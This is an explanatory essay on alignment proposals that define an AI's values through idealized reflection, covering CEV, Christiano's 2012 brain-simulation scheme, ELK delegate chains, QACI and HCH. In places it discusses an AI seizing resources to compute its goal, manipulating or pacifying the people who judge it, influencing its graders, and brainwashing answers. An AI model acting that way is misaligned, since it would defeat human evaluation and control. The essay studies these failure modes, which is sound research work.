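# Amplification and debate as routes to idealized reflection on values

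## What idealized reflection means and why it might be handed to a procedure

Idealized reflection is the thinking that a person or group would do about their values if they had more time, more knowledge and better help, and nothing distorted their judgment. Philosophers have long used the idea to explain what makes an act right or a life good. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, propose defining what a powerful AI should value as whatever people would conclude after such reflection. They would then approximate the reflection with a procedure a computer can run. Two leading candidates are amplification, which splits a hard question into parts and gives them to many copies of a person or model, and debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge.

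The motive is partly historical. Ancient Greeks thought slavery acceptable. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine Archimedes of Syracuse building a long-lasting artificial intellect with a fixed version of the Greek moral code. The machine would have had no defect by its maker's standards, and it would have kept applying them whatever people learned later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think people today are probably in a similar position, and that future civilizations may fault them both for problems they recognize but have failed to solve, such as poverty, and for problems they have not noticed.

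Suppose a government asks an AI system this year how much the suffering of a hen should count against the price of eggs. The system could derive a number from surveys or from what shoppers buy, and if it then helped run the food supply for decades, that number would become entrenched in policy. Nobody can say with much confidence whether later generations will see it the way we now see ancient Greek views on slavery. Better surveys would not resolve this uncertainty. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher, argued that even if everyone agreed on a moral claim, one could still ask whether they were right, and that the whole world may once have agreed on views that turned out to be mistaken.

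Leaving the machine's values open to change is not enough, because most possible changes would be for the worse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice. Archimedes would have needed a way of revising the moral code that he had reason to trust, even though he could not say what was wrong with the code. Nor could he simply have told the machine to do what is right. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, points out that the same Greeks would have to give the machine a question it can compute, and the word "right" alone does not supply one.

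A sceptic will object that the example is biased, because every society judges moral history by the values it ended up with. A society that had moved from abolition to slavery might have called that progress too. So a method of revising values needs more in its favour than people's current approval of its results. Defenders of idealized reflection look at how people changed their minds. They count a change in favour of the new belief if it came from learning more and reasoning better, but not if it came from fatigue, propaganda or chance.

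### Ideal observers, ideal advisors and reflective equilibrium

Philosophical versions of this idea predate AI alignment. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Among other qualities, an ideal observer knows and vividly perceives all the non-ethical facts. The philosopher Jason Kawall stresses that such theories are distinctive because they hold that acts are right because the observer would favour them, not merely that the observer is good at detecting which acts are right.

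Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) instead uses an ideal advisor to explain what is good for a particular person, A. The advisor, A+, is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. What A+ wants for himself doesn't count. For example, A+ has no wish to learn more because he already knows everything, but A may badly need to.

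Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. He also knows that Lonnie wouldn't much enjoy the fluids. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's opinion follows from those facts rather than creating them.

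Railton differs here from the ideal-observer theories that Kawall describes, and the difference matters in practice to someone building an AI. If reflection detects values, then even a carefully run reflection could get them wrong, and outside evidence could count against its result. But if reflection constitutes values, a correctly run procedure cannot be wrong, so the difficulty lies entirely in describing the ideal conditions. David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* gives a general schema on which something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists the questions this leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The designers of an AI procedure have to answer both, by stipulation if they have no argument.

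Reflective equilibrium is a different approach that does not involve a perfectly informed being. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in the 1950s. People justify rules of inference by the particular inferences they accept, and use the rules to correct particular inferences, going back and forth until the two fit. John Rawls applied the method to justice and gave the resulting state its name. A man who believes both that no person may own another and that he may keep his slaves has to give up one of these beliefs. He is in equilibrium when his beliefs need no more adjustments of this kind.

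Alignment researchers use the term "reflective equilibrium" more loosely. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell begin with why people's direct answers about values are unreliable. People are biased, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more thinking than a human can do. In other cases the correct answer depends on a community's customs, and asking one person the wrong way will miss it. Alignment could instead mean matching the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out to them, had all the world's knowledge to hand and could think for as long as they liked. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, though it resembles Railton's A+ more than Rawls's mutual adjustment. The two can give different results, since a slaveholder who knows little of the world might arrive at a perfectly consistent set of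 beliefs. Irving and Askell think it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans.

### From what a person wants to what she would want

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for the general strategy of giving an AI a criterion or method for finding its values and having it work out what that implies. He proposes this because people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. He hopes that a superintelligence, being better at cognitive work than humans, might see past the errors and confusions in human thinking. People still make a moral choice under this strategy, because somebody has to pick the method. Gabriel argues that whoever selects the training examples of fairness or humility for an AI has likewise already taken a view on what those virtues are.

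Much alignment research sets that choice aside. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This is intent alignment, and it concerns only motives. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes. In Syracuse, an intent-aligned machine would have helped its owner manage his slaves. Christiano explicitly separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from figuring out which thing is right. The stereotypical alignment failure, as he described it on the podcast AXRP (2021), is an AI at cross purposes with humanity, such as one that wants paperclips when people want to flourish.

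A value target is the set of values an AI is meant to serve when it aims at good outcomes and not only at obeying. The Alignment Forum post *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* illustrates the difference between serving someone's values and following their intentions: an employer may want their parents well looked after without intending for an employee to do it. An AI would need a value target if it pursued all of its principal's goals unasked, but not if it stuck to what its principal intended for it.

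Researchers disagree about whether anyone has to supply a value target. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasts an AI that learns a person's preferences about the very long run with one that learns her current subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He thinks the narrow kind can achieve more than it first appears, because people's subgoals include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against basing alignment on preferences at all, because people construct them from reasons and values and revise them across contexts. It proposes that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. If this is right, a society could use many AI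 systems without ever settling what a fully reflective humanity would want. The proposal is weaker where a system's actions affect parties who cannot negotiate, such as the hen.

For those who do want a target, Christiano's essay proposes the central idea, which is to make the AI's goal whatever a person would judge valuable after deliberating under better conditions. A tool built to find out what she wants can help her think. It can learn enough about her immediate aims to catch errors in her deliberation, assuming she would count them as errors herself, without understanding her deepest values. Her deliberation improves further with plenty of time, a large community of advisors and automated tools.

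In another essay, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the idea as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible world $w$:

$U(w)$ = the rating a person would give $w$ once her idealized reflection was complete.

The AI would take whichever action makes the expected value of $U$ highest. But whole worlds are enormous objects, and to evaluate them people might have to think so long that they became very different from who they are today. Christiano therefore suggests a second function, over actions:

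$U'(a)$ = the rating she would give the action $a$ itself, once the same reflection was complete.

With $U'$, the reflection also covers predicting what an action would lead to and deciding how to weigh uncertain results. An AI can start without knowing the outcome of the reflection. If it is unsure whether a reflective public would give hens a little weight or a lot, it can avoid steps that would be terrible on either view and hard to undo.

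The step assumes that a helper can tell errors from changes of mind without already knowing what the person most deeply values. That is plausible for a slip in arithmetic, but much less so for someone who watches footage from a slaughterhouse and comes away with a different view of eggs. One observer will say that vivid images overwhelmed the viewer's judgment, and another that the viewer finally took in the facts. Which of them is right depends partly on how much the hens matter.

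### Definition, advice and training signal

There are three things one can do with the answer that a reflection procedure gives, and they carry different risks.

Idealized reflection can serve as a definition of value. The question "How much does a hen's suffering count?" then means "How much would we say it counts, after the reflection?" Nobody has to carry out the reflection, since the AI can reason about what it would produce. The danger is that if the process as specified would end in fanaticism, fanaticism becomes the goal, and there is no further standard by which to reject it. Christiano accepts that a process people would trust with the entire future has to meet a much higher bar than one that only works out the consequences of present actions.

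People can also take the answer as advice and still decide for themselves. A minister might learn that most lines of argument favour giving hens more weight, read the arguments, and leave the law as it is. This keeps the human veto, but the veto is less useful if the reasoning is too long for anyone to follow, or if the adviser is persuasive enough to change the people who hold it. Christiano sketches a hopeful version in which people working with AI assistants form very sophisticated plans of their own, so an AI may only ever need to help with their short-term goals.

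Developers can use the answer as a training signal to decide which of a model's outputs to reward. Irving and Askell describe a basic loop in which developers ask people a large number of questions about what is better or worse, train a model on the replies, and optimize the AI system to score well according to that model. A reflection procedure would replace the quick replies with considered ones. For this purpose, somebody has to actually run the procedure many times at a tolerable cost, so developers get a rough approximation of reflection, and the AI generalizes from it, including its faults. But developers can test the result and train again. Irving and Askell also want a system to recognize when a question depends on disagreement between people, and then to choose an action that is reasonable either way or return the question for more human deliberation.

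### Three proposals

Amplification makes a person or model more capable by letting it consult many copies of itself or AI assistants. To answer a moral question about hens, the person or model might ask one helper about the neuroscience of pain, another about the history of similar moral disputes, and a third to check the draft answer for inconsistencies. Developers can then train a fast model to imitate this slow system, a step called distillation, and repeat the process starting from the better model. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized limit, in which a person consults copies of herself who can each consult further copies.

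In debate, two AI systems argue against each other about a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell hope that honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a false claim or point out a bias that might mislead the judge. But they warn that a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed could push the debaters toward dishonesty.

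Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the oldest of the three. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for a "Friendly" AI. In the later version in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would do this only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Yudkowsky proposes CEV only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets.

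## Defining good outcomes by a long hypothetical deliberation

A machine can use Christiano's function $U(w)$, the rating a person would give a world after idealized reflection, only once someone defines the person and the reflection mathematically. He had attempted this in a 2012 blog post, *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The scheme places a mathematical model of one person's brain in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and lets the simulated person think for as long as they like. The AI's goal then depends on the output of this deliberation.

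Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without caveats or restrictions and without an obviously terrible result. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. But critics can look for specific flaws in an exact definition. He also thought that people facing a possible catastrophe might do better to work on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even if that person is hypothetical.

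### A brain, a computer and a number

The definition begins with a function $H$, which describes how one particular person would respond to anything she might see. Nobody can write such a function down, so the scheme specifies it indirectly. Developers collect neuroimaging data from a volunteer, and $H$ is the brain model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. Nobody has to run the search, because describing it is enough to define $H$.

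The person's surroundings are a second mathematical object, $T$, an idealized computer that she can program and whose results she can read. $T$ could be a textbook Turing machine or a version of Python with unlimited memory. Because none of this is physical, a program that would outlast the universe still returns its result. Only a program that never finishes is a danger, since it could hang the whole deliberation. $T$ could stop any program that runs for more than, say, a million years, but the deliberators will eventually want computations of any length, so a time limit can't protect them permanently.

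At the end the process outputs a number. Retellings often have the simulated person write out a complete utility function, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the scheme, does. Christiano's version is stranger. Writing $T(H)$ for the final output when this person uses this computer, the AI's utility is simply

$U = T(H)$,

a single value between, say, 0 and 1, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

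$U$ can depend on what the AI does, even though it is a fixed mathematical quantity, because the people inside the calculation can use their computer to simulate the outside world, including the AI, and set $U$ according to what they see it do. The simulated AI runs the same program as the real one, so it makes the same choices. The AI therefore looks for the action $a$ that gives the highest expected value of $U$, conditional on taking $a$. If the deliberators conclude after long thought that a hen's suffering matters a great deal, and they see the AI fill the country with cages, they set $U$ near 0.

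The deliberators have more power if they grade the AI than if they write rules for it. They could give high marks only to an AI that replaces itself with a different kind of agent, which they designed after learning things the AI's first makers never knew. So they may never have to express human values as a formula.

The AI doesn't need to run this deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number using theorems about how primes thin out, and Christiano hoped an AI could reason about $U$ in a similar way. People already suspect that a thoughtful person with unlimited time would rate torture poorly, and an AI that reasons as well as people do should suspect it too.

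But until the AI has worked out that much, nothing in its goal protects anyone. It might decide that the best first step is to turn everything within reach into computers so that it can calculate $U$ properly. One can answer that an AI clever enough to see why $U$ gives it a reason to take over the world is also clever enough to see that it should do so without destroying it. This answer assumes that the AI realizes the second point before it acts on the first.

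### Objections to the 2012 scheme

The argument about torture assumes that an AI can draw every conclusion about $U$ that people can, and the computer engineer Wei Dai gave an example in which it can't. Suppose the developers replace the brain data in the definition with its cryptographic hash, a short string that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can feasibly turn back into it, and add an instruction to search through all possible data until something matches. If the hash is long enough to rule out accidental matches, the search ends at the original scan, and $U$ is the same number as before. People who know where the hash came from can still say that torture probably scores badly, but an AI that has only the formula can't, because it would first have to break the hash.

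The real scheme uses a scan, which contains far more usable information. But the AI would still have to extract a working model of a human from it, using whatever computing power it had at the start, and Dai thought this implausible even for an AI with nearly enough power to emulate a brain. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow the models people already have of one another, or simply ask them. Dai asked what questions it would put to them, since nobody can formally define "torture". The AI can learn a lot about people by talking to them, but this only helps if it has some reason to treat their words as evidence about $U$, and the formula doesn't supply one. Dai had the stronger argument, and Christiano later named the same problem as his basic concern about the 2012 version.

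Another worry is that the AI and its graders can influence each other. The graders have to think about the AI to grade it, and an AI that can foresee their reactions might choose whatever policy gets the highest grade for the least effort. It could, for example, cooperate only with graders who set easy tests. The natural defence is to keep the AI out by having the simulated graders take no input from the outer world and refuse to run a copy of the AI, as they would any other dangerous program. Christiano partly agreed, but said that once the graders are powerful enough, they have to let the AI in to control it. The defence therefore works only if they learn to resist the AI's influence before they first model it closely, and nobody outside the calculation can check whether they have.

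Another concern is that the founder starts out alone. Someone locked in a box and told to spend the rest of their life deciding whether to cure a stranger of cancer might, after ten years, be ill or resentful enough to give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power isn't in this position. She would first make herself a very pleasant place to work, and then a community to work with, made up of copies of herself (as in HCH), emulations of other people, or people found by simulating worlds like Earth.

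But building that community may be harder than answering the moral question. She has to create people who don't yet exist in her world and organize them to work productively. She also has to prevent value drift, a change in values that she wouldn't have endorsed beforehand, in herself and in all of them, starting before she has any colleagues to warn her. Because her early choices about her surroundings affect her later ones, a small difference at the start could lead to a very different number at the end (path dependence). She might also be tempted to simulate an attractive companion and put the work off indefinitely. She could perhaps proceed slowly, changing very little until she has help, but the scheme depends on her doing so.

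*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* attributes some of these difficulties to choices the developers must make. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so a good model of a brain might leave hunger out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. One compromise would be a model that gets hungry but makes no decisions until it has eaten. The developers would have to choose among these options, and also decide which senses to include, whose brain to scan and how long to let it think. These look like engineering decisions, but each could change the moral result. The essay objects that the scheme replaces the question of what is right, which people have worked on for thousands of years, with the less familiar question of how long to run the simulation.

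The complaint is much weaker if nearly every thoughtful person would reach the same answer given enough time, because the engineering choices would then make little difference to the result. The essay discusses this possibility but expresses doubt that anyone should stake the future on it. That doubt seems right, but it applies to every form of idealized reflection. The 2012 scheme is distinctive in applying all of the choices to one brain and one environment, with no second run to compare.

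Christiano himself raised the oddest objection. A volunteer who wakes up with an infinitely powerful computer would quickly realize that she is in a hypothetical situation, because real people don't have such computers. He said that if he made this discovery, his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people would change, perhaps a lot. Before the scan, the volunteer may have thought that simulated people matter little compared with flesh-and-blood ones, but now she and everyone she knows are simulated.

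The scheme amounts to a trade between the AI and the person deliberating. She can't act in our world, but she sets a number in hers, which is all the AI cares about. The AI can act in our world, so it looks after us in return for a high grade. This works as long as she still wants what is good for us. If people's real values turn out to be largely selfish, she and her colleagues could come to value themselves over the biological humans outside, and grade the AI accordingly. Her ordinary decency could also hinder the deliberation. One shortcut to a community is to simulate enough Earths to find some wise people, but most of these would contain terrible suffering, and a person who now thinks that simulated suffering counts would refuse to run them.

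Selfish values are also difficult for other kinds of indirect normativity, including CEV, because "what is good for me" refers to someone different when a simulated person says it. Christiano had no full answer to the problem of deliberators who know they are simulated, but he later changed the scheme so that as few of them as possible would find out.

### A chain of delegates

The revision appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a technical report from the Alignment Research Center. The report is mainly about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. Some of the AI's plans might end with the diamond gone and a doctored camera still showing it on its pedestal. An AI that correctly predicts the camera image must in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to say so when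 asked.

Even if researchers solve this problem for plain questions, such as whether the diamond is there or whether a person has eaten today, people still couldn't ask the AI how good the distant consequences of an action are. Judging those consequences might require concepts that nobody has yet, for example to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues therefore use the plain answers for the more modest task of choosing whom to trust next.

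In the simplest version, the AI considers many possible actions, and each leads to a possible world with people in it. Call the present person $H_0$. Then:

- $H_1$ is the person $H_0$ would most like to delegate to, out of everyone in the worlds the AI is considering. Usually this is a near-future version of $H_0$ herself.
- $H_2$ is the person $H_1$ would most like to delegate to, from the same set of worlds. $H_1$ doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would say.
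- The process goes on in this way for a long time, up to a final delegate, $H_{\text{limit}}$. The AI takes the action that it predicts $H_{\text{limit}}$ would like most.

Christiano and colleagues describe links of about a day, but this example uses a year because it is easier to picture. A minister in 2026 has to decide how much a hen's suffering should count. Her AI could run her affairs in several ways, each leading to a different version of her in 2027. One version is healthy and has spent the year reading about animal minds and arguing with people she respects. Another has been ill and has seen only an egg lobbyist. The 2026 minister asks the AI plain questions about how both have been living, and picks the first. She doesn't need to know what either has concluded about hens.

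The minister of 2027 then chooses among possible ministers of 2028, perhaps a little more shrewdly than her predecessor did. She can pass the job to another person if she is dying or has met someone wiser. After forty or fifty such choices, each looking no more than a year ahead, the minister might be someone who understands consciousness far better than anyone does today and can judge food policy on that basis.

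The AI in 2026 can't predict what this distant person will think about hens. Christiano and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because it can tell that she would want her predecessors to have stayed alive and sane, and would want some power to act on her conclusions. So the AI keeps people safe, gathers resources they can use flexibly later, and avoids closing off options. For example, it would advise the minister against signing a fifty-year contract for cages.

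Christiano gave two reasons for moving to this version. The main one, which came from Dai, was that it was never clear that an AI capable of gaining power could reason about the abstract definition of 2012. The new definition relies on predictions that such an AI would need anyway. An AI seeking power for itself has to think about how its future copies will use what it acquires, and thinking about how future people will use it is a similar task. The lesser reason was that the 2012 scheme depends on people in circumstances unlike anyone's, who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the new version, the delegates live in the real world with an AI to defend them. Ideally, he said, they would be indistinguishable from real people, so that none of them would infer from her surroundings that she is one of the people responsible for working out the utility function.

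There was also a research motive. If a chain of modest judgments is enough, then honest answers to plain questions may be enough too, and researchers don't have to teach an AI to explain things beyond human understanding.

Christiano and colleagues list some large assumptions that the proposal needs. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf. People must be content for AI systems to do what present moral standards treat as basic, and otherwise wait until someone has worked out what is good. The AI and the delegates must both be capable of basic reasoning about the situation. The second assumption is not morally neutral, because if the minister's eventual successor decides that hens matter a great deal, people will still have treated hens by the standards of 2026 throughout the deliberation.

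A chain is also vulnerable to small mistakes. If each yearly choice had an independent 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, a chain of a hundred links would avoid such an error only about 37% of the time. The 1% is invented, but small risks compound over a long chain whatever the exact figure. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as essentially inevitable, because people already make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hope that their later selves will choose well. They say it is "not at all clear" whether the process leads somewhere good, but that the question is much the same without AI.

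That comparison is partly fair, but an ordinary person's mistakes affect mostly her own life, and other people can go on disagreeing with her. A powerful AI that acts on the predicted end of one chain removes some of that protection.

### Judges outside the worlds they judge

If we judge whether a future is good by asking the people who live in it, an AI that aims at their approval can win it in two ways. It can get them what they want, for instance by making money in a competitive economy, or it can turn them into people who are easily pleased, which may take much less work. For example, if it persuaded everyone that hens feel nothing, everyone would report being happy with the food supply.

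Christiano and colleagues try to remove the incentive by separating the person who evaluates a world from the people in it. A delegate in one possible future judges a different possible future, using the AI's predictions about what happens there. The AI gains nothing by making the people in that second future complacent, because they don't evaluate it. The idea comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), where researchers call it decoupling.

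Deliberation doesn't help if somebody has tampered with the judge. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing in her deliberation looks wrong to her or to anyone else. Plain questions won't uncover the manipulation, because no human understands why the advertisement works. Christiano and colleagues suggest also considering the many other advertisements she might have seen instead. Beforehand, she would have had no preference among them, and almost all of the resulting versions of her think that a world of paperclips is bad, so the AI should discount the one who disagrees. This approach doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation, as long as it is rare among the possibilities.

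They offer a counterexample to trusting the majority of possible selves. Suppose that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, without obvious symptoms, and only the normal mix keeps them sane. An AI that trusts the majority would conclude that deliberation properly leads to madness. They therefore want the presumption in favour of the majority to give way when one set of conditions is closest to those in which humans have historically lived. This is sensible, but it brings back a judgment about which conditions are good for thinking, which the averaging was supposed to make unnecessary. They also don't know whether an AI could reliably work out what would have happened if it or its adversaries had acted differently, as the method requires.

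When discussing the revision, Christiano conceded that separating judges from worlds has another drawback. $H_{\text{limit}}$ is busy with her own life. One could copy her into a virtual room, brief her and ask what the AI should do in 2026, but the copy would know that she isn't in the real world, so the problem of 2012 would return. Christiano would prefer to ask each delegate only what she wants for her own future. If the AI then finds that it can't deliver this because it failed to gather resources earlier, it goes back and considers another path, and the delegate never has to know that it rejected the one leading to her world.

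Christiano didn't think the strong form of this could work. A delegate may become wise enough to see that something in her past was a mistake, but she has every reason not to report it, because the AI would then choose a different past and she would never exist. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and rate it highly for that reason alone. The AI would then have little incentive to do better, and correcting for this could mean giving up the separation that protects against manipulation. Christiano said it isn't clear how to handle the problem, and that other attempts to define values either have a worse form of it or avoid it only by being vague.

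### Asking what someone would have answered

Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a later relative of the 2012 scheme, returns to an exact mathematical goal but does not use a brain scan. A real person receives a question on a computer and some time later produces an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Each imagined substitution is a query, and a series of queries in which every answer supplies the next question could stand in for a long deliberation. An index of the research, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, accordingly lists QACI as a way of implementing CEV or a long reflection.

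QACI is attractive because the AI has to locate only two pieces of data, the question and the answer, and the causal link that runs between them through a human being. Orthogonal, the group that developed QACI, considers this an easier target than a physical substance such as diamond, which an AI would have to recognize however its picture of physics changed. The person answering is also in ordinary circumstances, at least until she reads the first substituted question and realizes that she isn't. But the scheme gives power to whoever fills this role. Orthogonal accepts this because QACI is meant to implement the user's values, and grants that if the user really wanted diamonds, QACI would produce diamonds.

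## Amplification as a model of a person's considered judgment

The person in Christiano's 2012 scheme starts alone and has to build a community before she can think well. HCH, described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018), gives her a community from the start, made up entirely of copies of herself. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine.

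Write $H(Q, M)$ for the answer that a person H gives to the question $Q$ when she can put further questions to $M$. Then

$\text{HCH}(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH})$.

HCH's answer is whatever H says when she can consult HCH itself. Christiano called this his best way so far of precisely specifying "a human's enlightened judgment". He also said it had plenty of problems, and in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* he called it "a pretty problematic model" with few alternatives.

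The definition is attractive because each step in it is ordinary, even if the number of copies is strange. It is easy to picture a woman who reads a question, writes some smaller ones, reads the replies and answers, whereas nobody knows how to describe the unlimited imagination of Railton's ideal advisor. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter called cousin_it asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and ten queries, and the tree had ten levels. That tree contains about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of thought, though no copy thinks for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that, starting without calculus, the tree could work out general relativity, at least if the copies could refer one another to work done elsewhere in it. He added that most people were less optimistic, and cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

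### More than one solution

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so several different things may satisfy the definition. Suppose the minister from the earlier examples has to decide whether farming fish is wrong. If she passes the question on word for word and repeats whatever comes back, then "yes", "no" and any nonsense are all consistent with the definition. The same commenter gave a more sinister example, in which HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as their own answer. This would also satisfy the definition, because every copy would be replying just as H would in her place. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions need not end, knowing everything about H doesn't determine what HCH is. Someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

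One repair is to let H pass on only questions that are simpler than the one she received, by some measure that can't go down forever. Another is to limit the depth:

- $\text{HCH}_0(Q)$ = what H says about $Q$ on her own.
- $\text{HCH}_n(Q) = H(Q, \text{HCH}_{n-1})$.

Each level depends only on the one below, so there is exactly one answer for every $n$. But somebody has to choose $n$, and the answer at depth nine may differ from the answer at depth ten. Limiting the depth also doesn't keep out the brainwashing text, since a copy near the bottom could produce it and the others could pass it upwards.

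Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, doubted that the copies add anything. If they only do work that Hugh would have done himself, they produce his unaided answer sooner. That would disappoint someone who hoped for a superhuman mathematician, but it would be a success for a question of values, because the answer Hugh would reach alone, given a few thousand years, is roughly what defenders of idealized reflection want to know.

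### A tree for fish farming

Suppose the minister has one day to answer "Is it wrong to farm fish for food?" She might send out these subquestions:

| Subquestion | Kind | What a copy might ask in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Can fish feel pain? | Factual | Do injured fish behave differently, and do painkillers reverse the change? |
| What happens to a fish on a typical farm? | Factual | How crowded are the tanks? How long does slaughter take? |
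| What would happen if the farms closed? | Factual | What would people eat instead? What other work is there nearby? |
| How much does a fish's pain matter compared with a hen's? | Weight | Would I spare one hen or ten fish? Does my answer depend on what they look like? |
| Is it wrong to kill an animal painlessly if it has no plans for its future? | Principle | What would this imply about a newborn baby? |
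| Do many small harms add up to a great one? | Principle | Are there cases where I refuse to add them up? |

A good biologist could take over the factual questions and would probably answer them better than H. The questions about weight and principle have to go to H, because the aim is to find out what she would conclude. Like a moral philosopher, each copy of H can imagine a case, notice her reaction, look for a principle behind it and ask other copies for counterexamples. Every copy in the tree can draw on H's moral reactions, which is an advantage over sending the question to a committee of strangers.

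Suppose these are the replies. Fish very probably feel pain, and slaughter is often slow. Closing the farms would hurt a few towns. A fish's pain counts for less than a hen's but for more than nothing, painless killing is a minor wrong at worst, and small harms add up. Besides weighing these replies, the minister at the top has to judge whether the list of questions was complete. For example, nobody asked whether breeding a creature only to kill it shows contempt for it. She also has to decide what "wrong" means here, since she may avoid a practice herself without wanting to ban it or blame a fish farmer for it.

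The replies may also rest on incompatible reasons. One copy may have discounted fish on the grounds that they lack self-awareness, while another, thinking about hens, decided that self-awareness is irrelevant. Reflective equilibrium is harder to reach because the tree divides the minister's beliefs among copies who work separately. The minister can ask another copy to check for consistency, but she has to suspect a conflict first and fit both arguments into the question.

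The factual and moral questions are also hard to separate. Whether fish feel pain depends partly on which inner states count as pain, so a copy who seems to be reporting biology may be settling a moral issue on everyone's behalf. The subquestions in the table suit someone who thinks the wrongness of a practice is the sum of its harms. Someone who thinks it depends on what the practice expresses about those who take part can delegate much less, because she is judging the practice as a whole. The tree may therefore favour moral theories that divide easily into parts, even if H would have rejected them after thinking the whole question through alone.

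### Weak and strong HCH

In the version described so far, called weak HCH, each copy receives a question and returns an answer. In strong HCH, a copy can converse with the copies she consults, and their messages can include pointers to other copies, which let the recipient question those copies directly. Instead of sending her consistency checker two long arguments, the minister could send pointers to the two copies that made them, and the checker could cross-examine both. This removes much of the practical difficulty with conflicting replies, though somebody still has to think of making the check.

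The two versions also differ in what they can compute. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* replaces H with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and assumes that the AI models are trained perfectly. On these assumptions, weak HCH can solve every problem in the class EXP, where the number of steps a computer needs may grow exponentially with the question's length. Strong HCH can solve every problem in the class R, the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually.

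In the proof for weak HCH, the copies simulate a Turing machine, a simple computer with a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. To find the machine's state at step $i$, a copy asks for the machine's state at step $i-1$ and for the symbols under the head and on either side of it. She then applies the machine's rule and reports the result. The number of steps may be astronomical, but $i$ is short enough to write down, so no copy handles anything long.

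This result is about computational power. H exercises no judgment in the proof, and no copy of H needs to know what the program is for, so the result gives no reason to think that a very large tree would make wise judgments about fish.

### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody can consult a billion copies of a minister, so Christiano also defined versions that replace the perfect copy with something people might build:

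- $\text{HCH}^P$ uses a prediction algorithm $P$. It is $P$'s prediction of what H would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^P$.
- $\text{max-HCH}^A$ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm $A$. It is the output $A$ chooses when it tries to get the highest score from H, who can consult $\text{max-HCH}^A$ before scoring.
- $\text{HCH}^{\text{market}}$ is a market's prediction of what H would say after consulting $\text{HCH}^{\text{market}}$.

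$\text{HCH}^P$ would usually be less accurate than $P$'s best prediction of HCH, because the H it predicts has only an imperfect helper to consult, but it is easier to implement. Similarly, Arbital contrasts max-HCH with an AI that picks whichever output the ideal HCH would score highest. The second AI seems much more likely to act well, but developers couldn't train it by ordinary methods because nobody can tell it what HCH's scores are.

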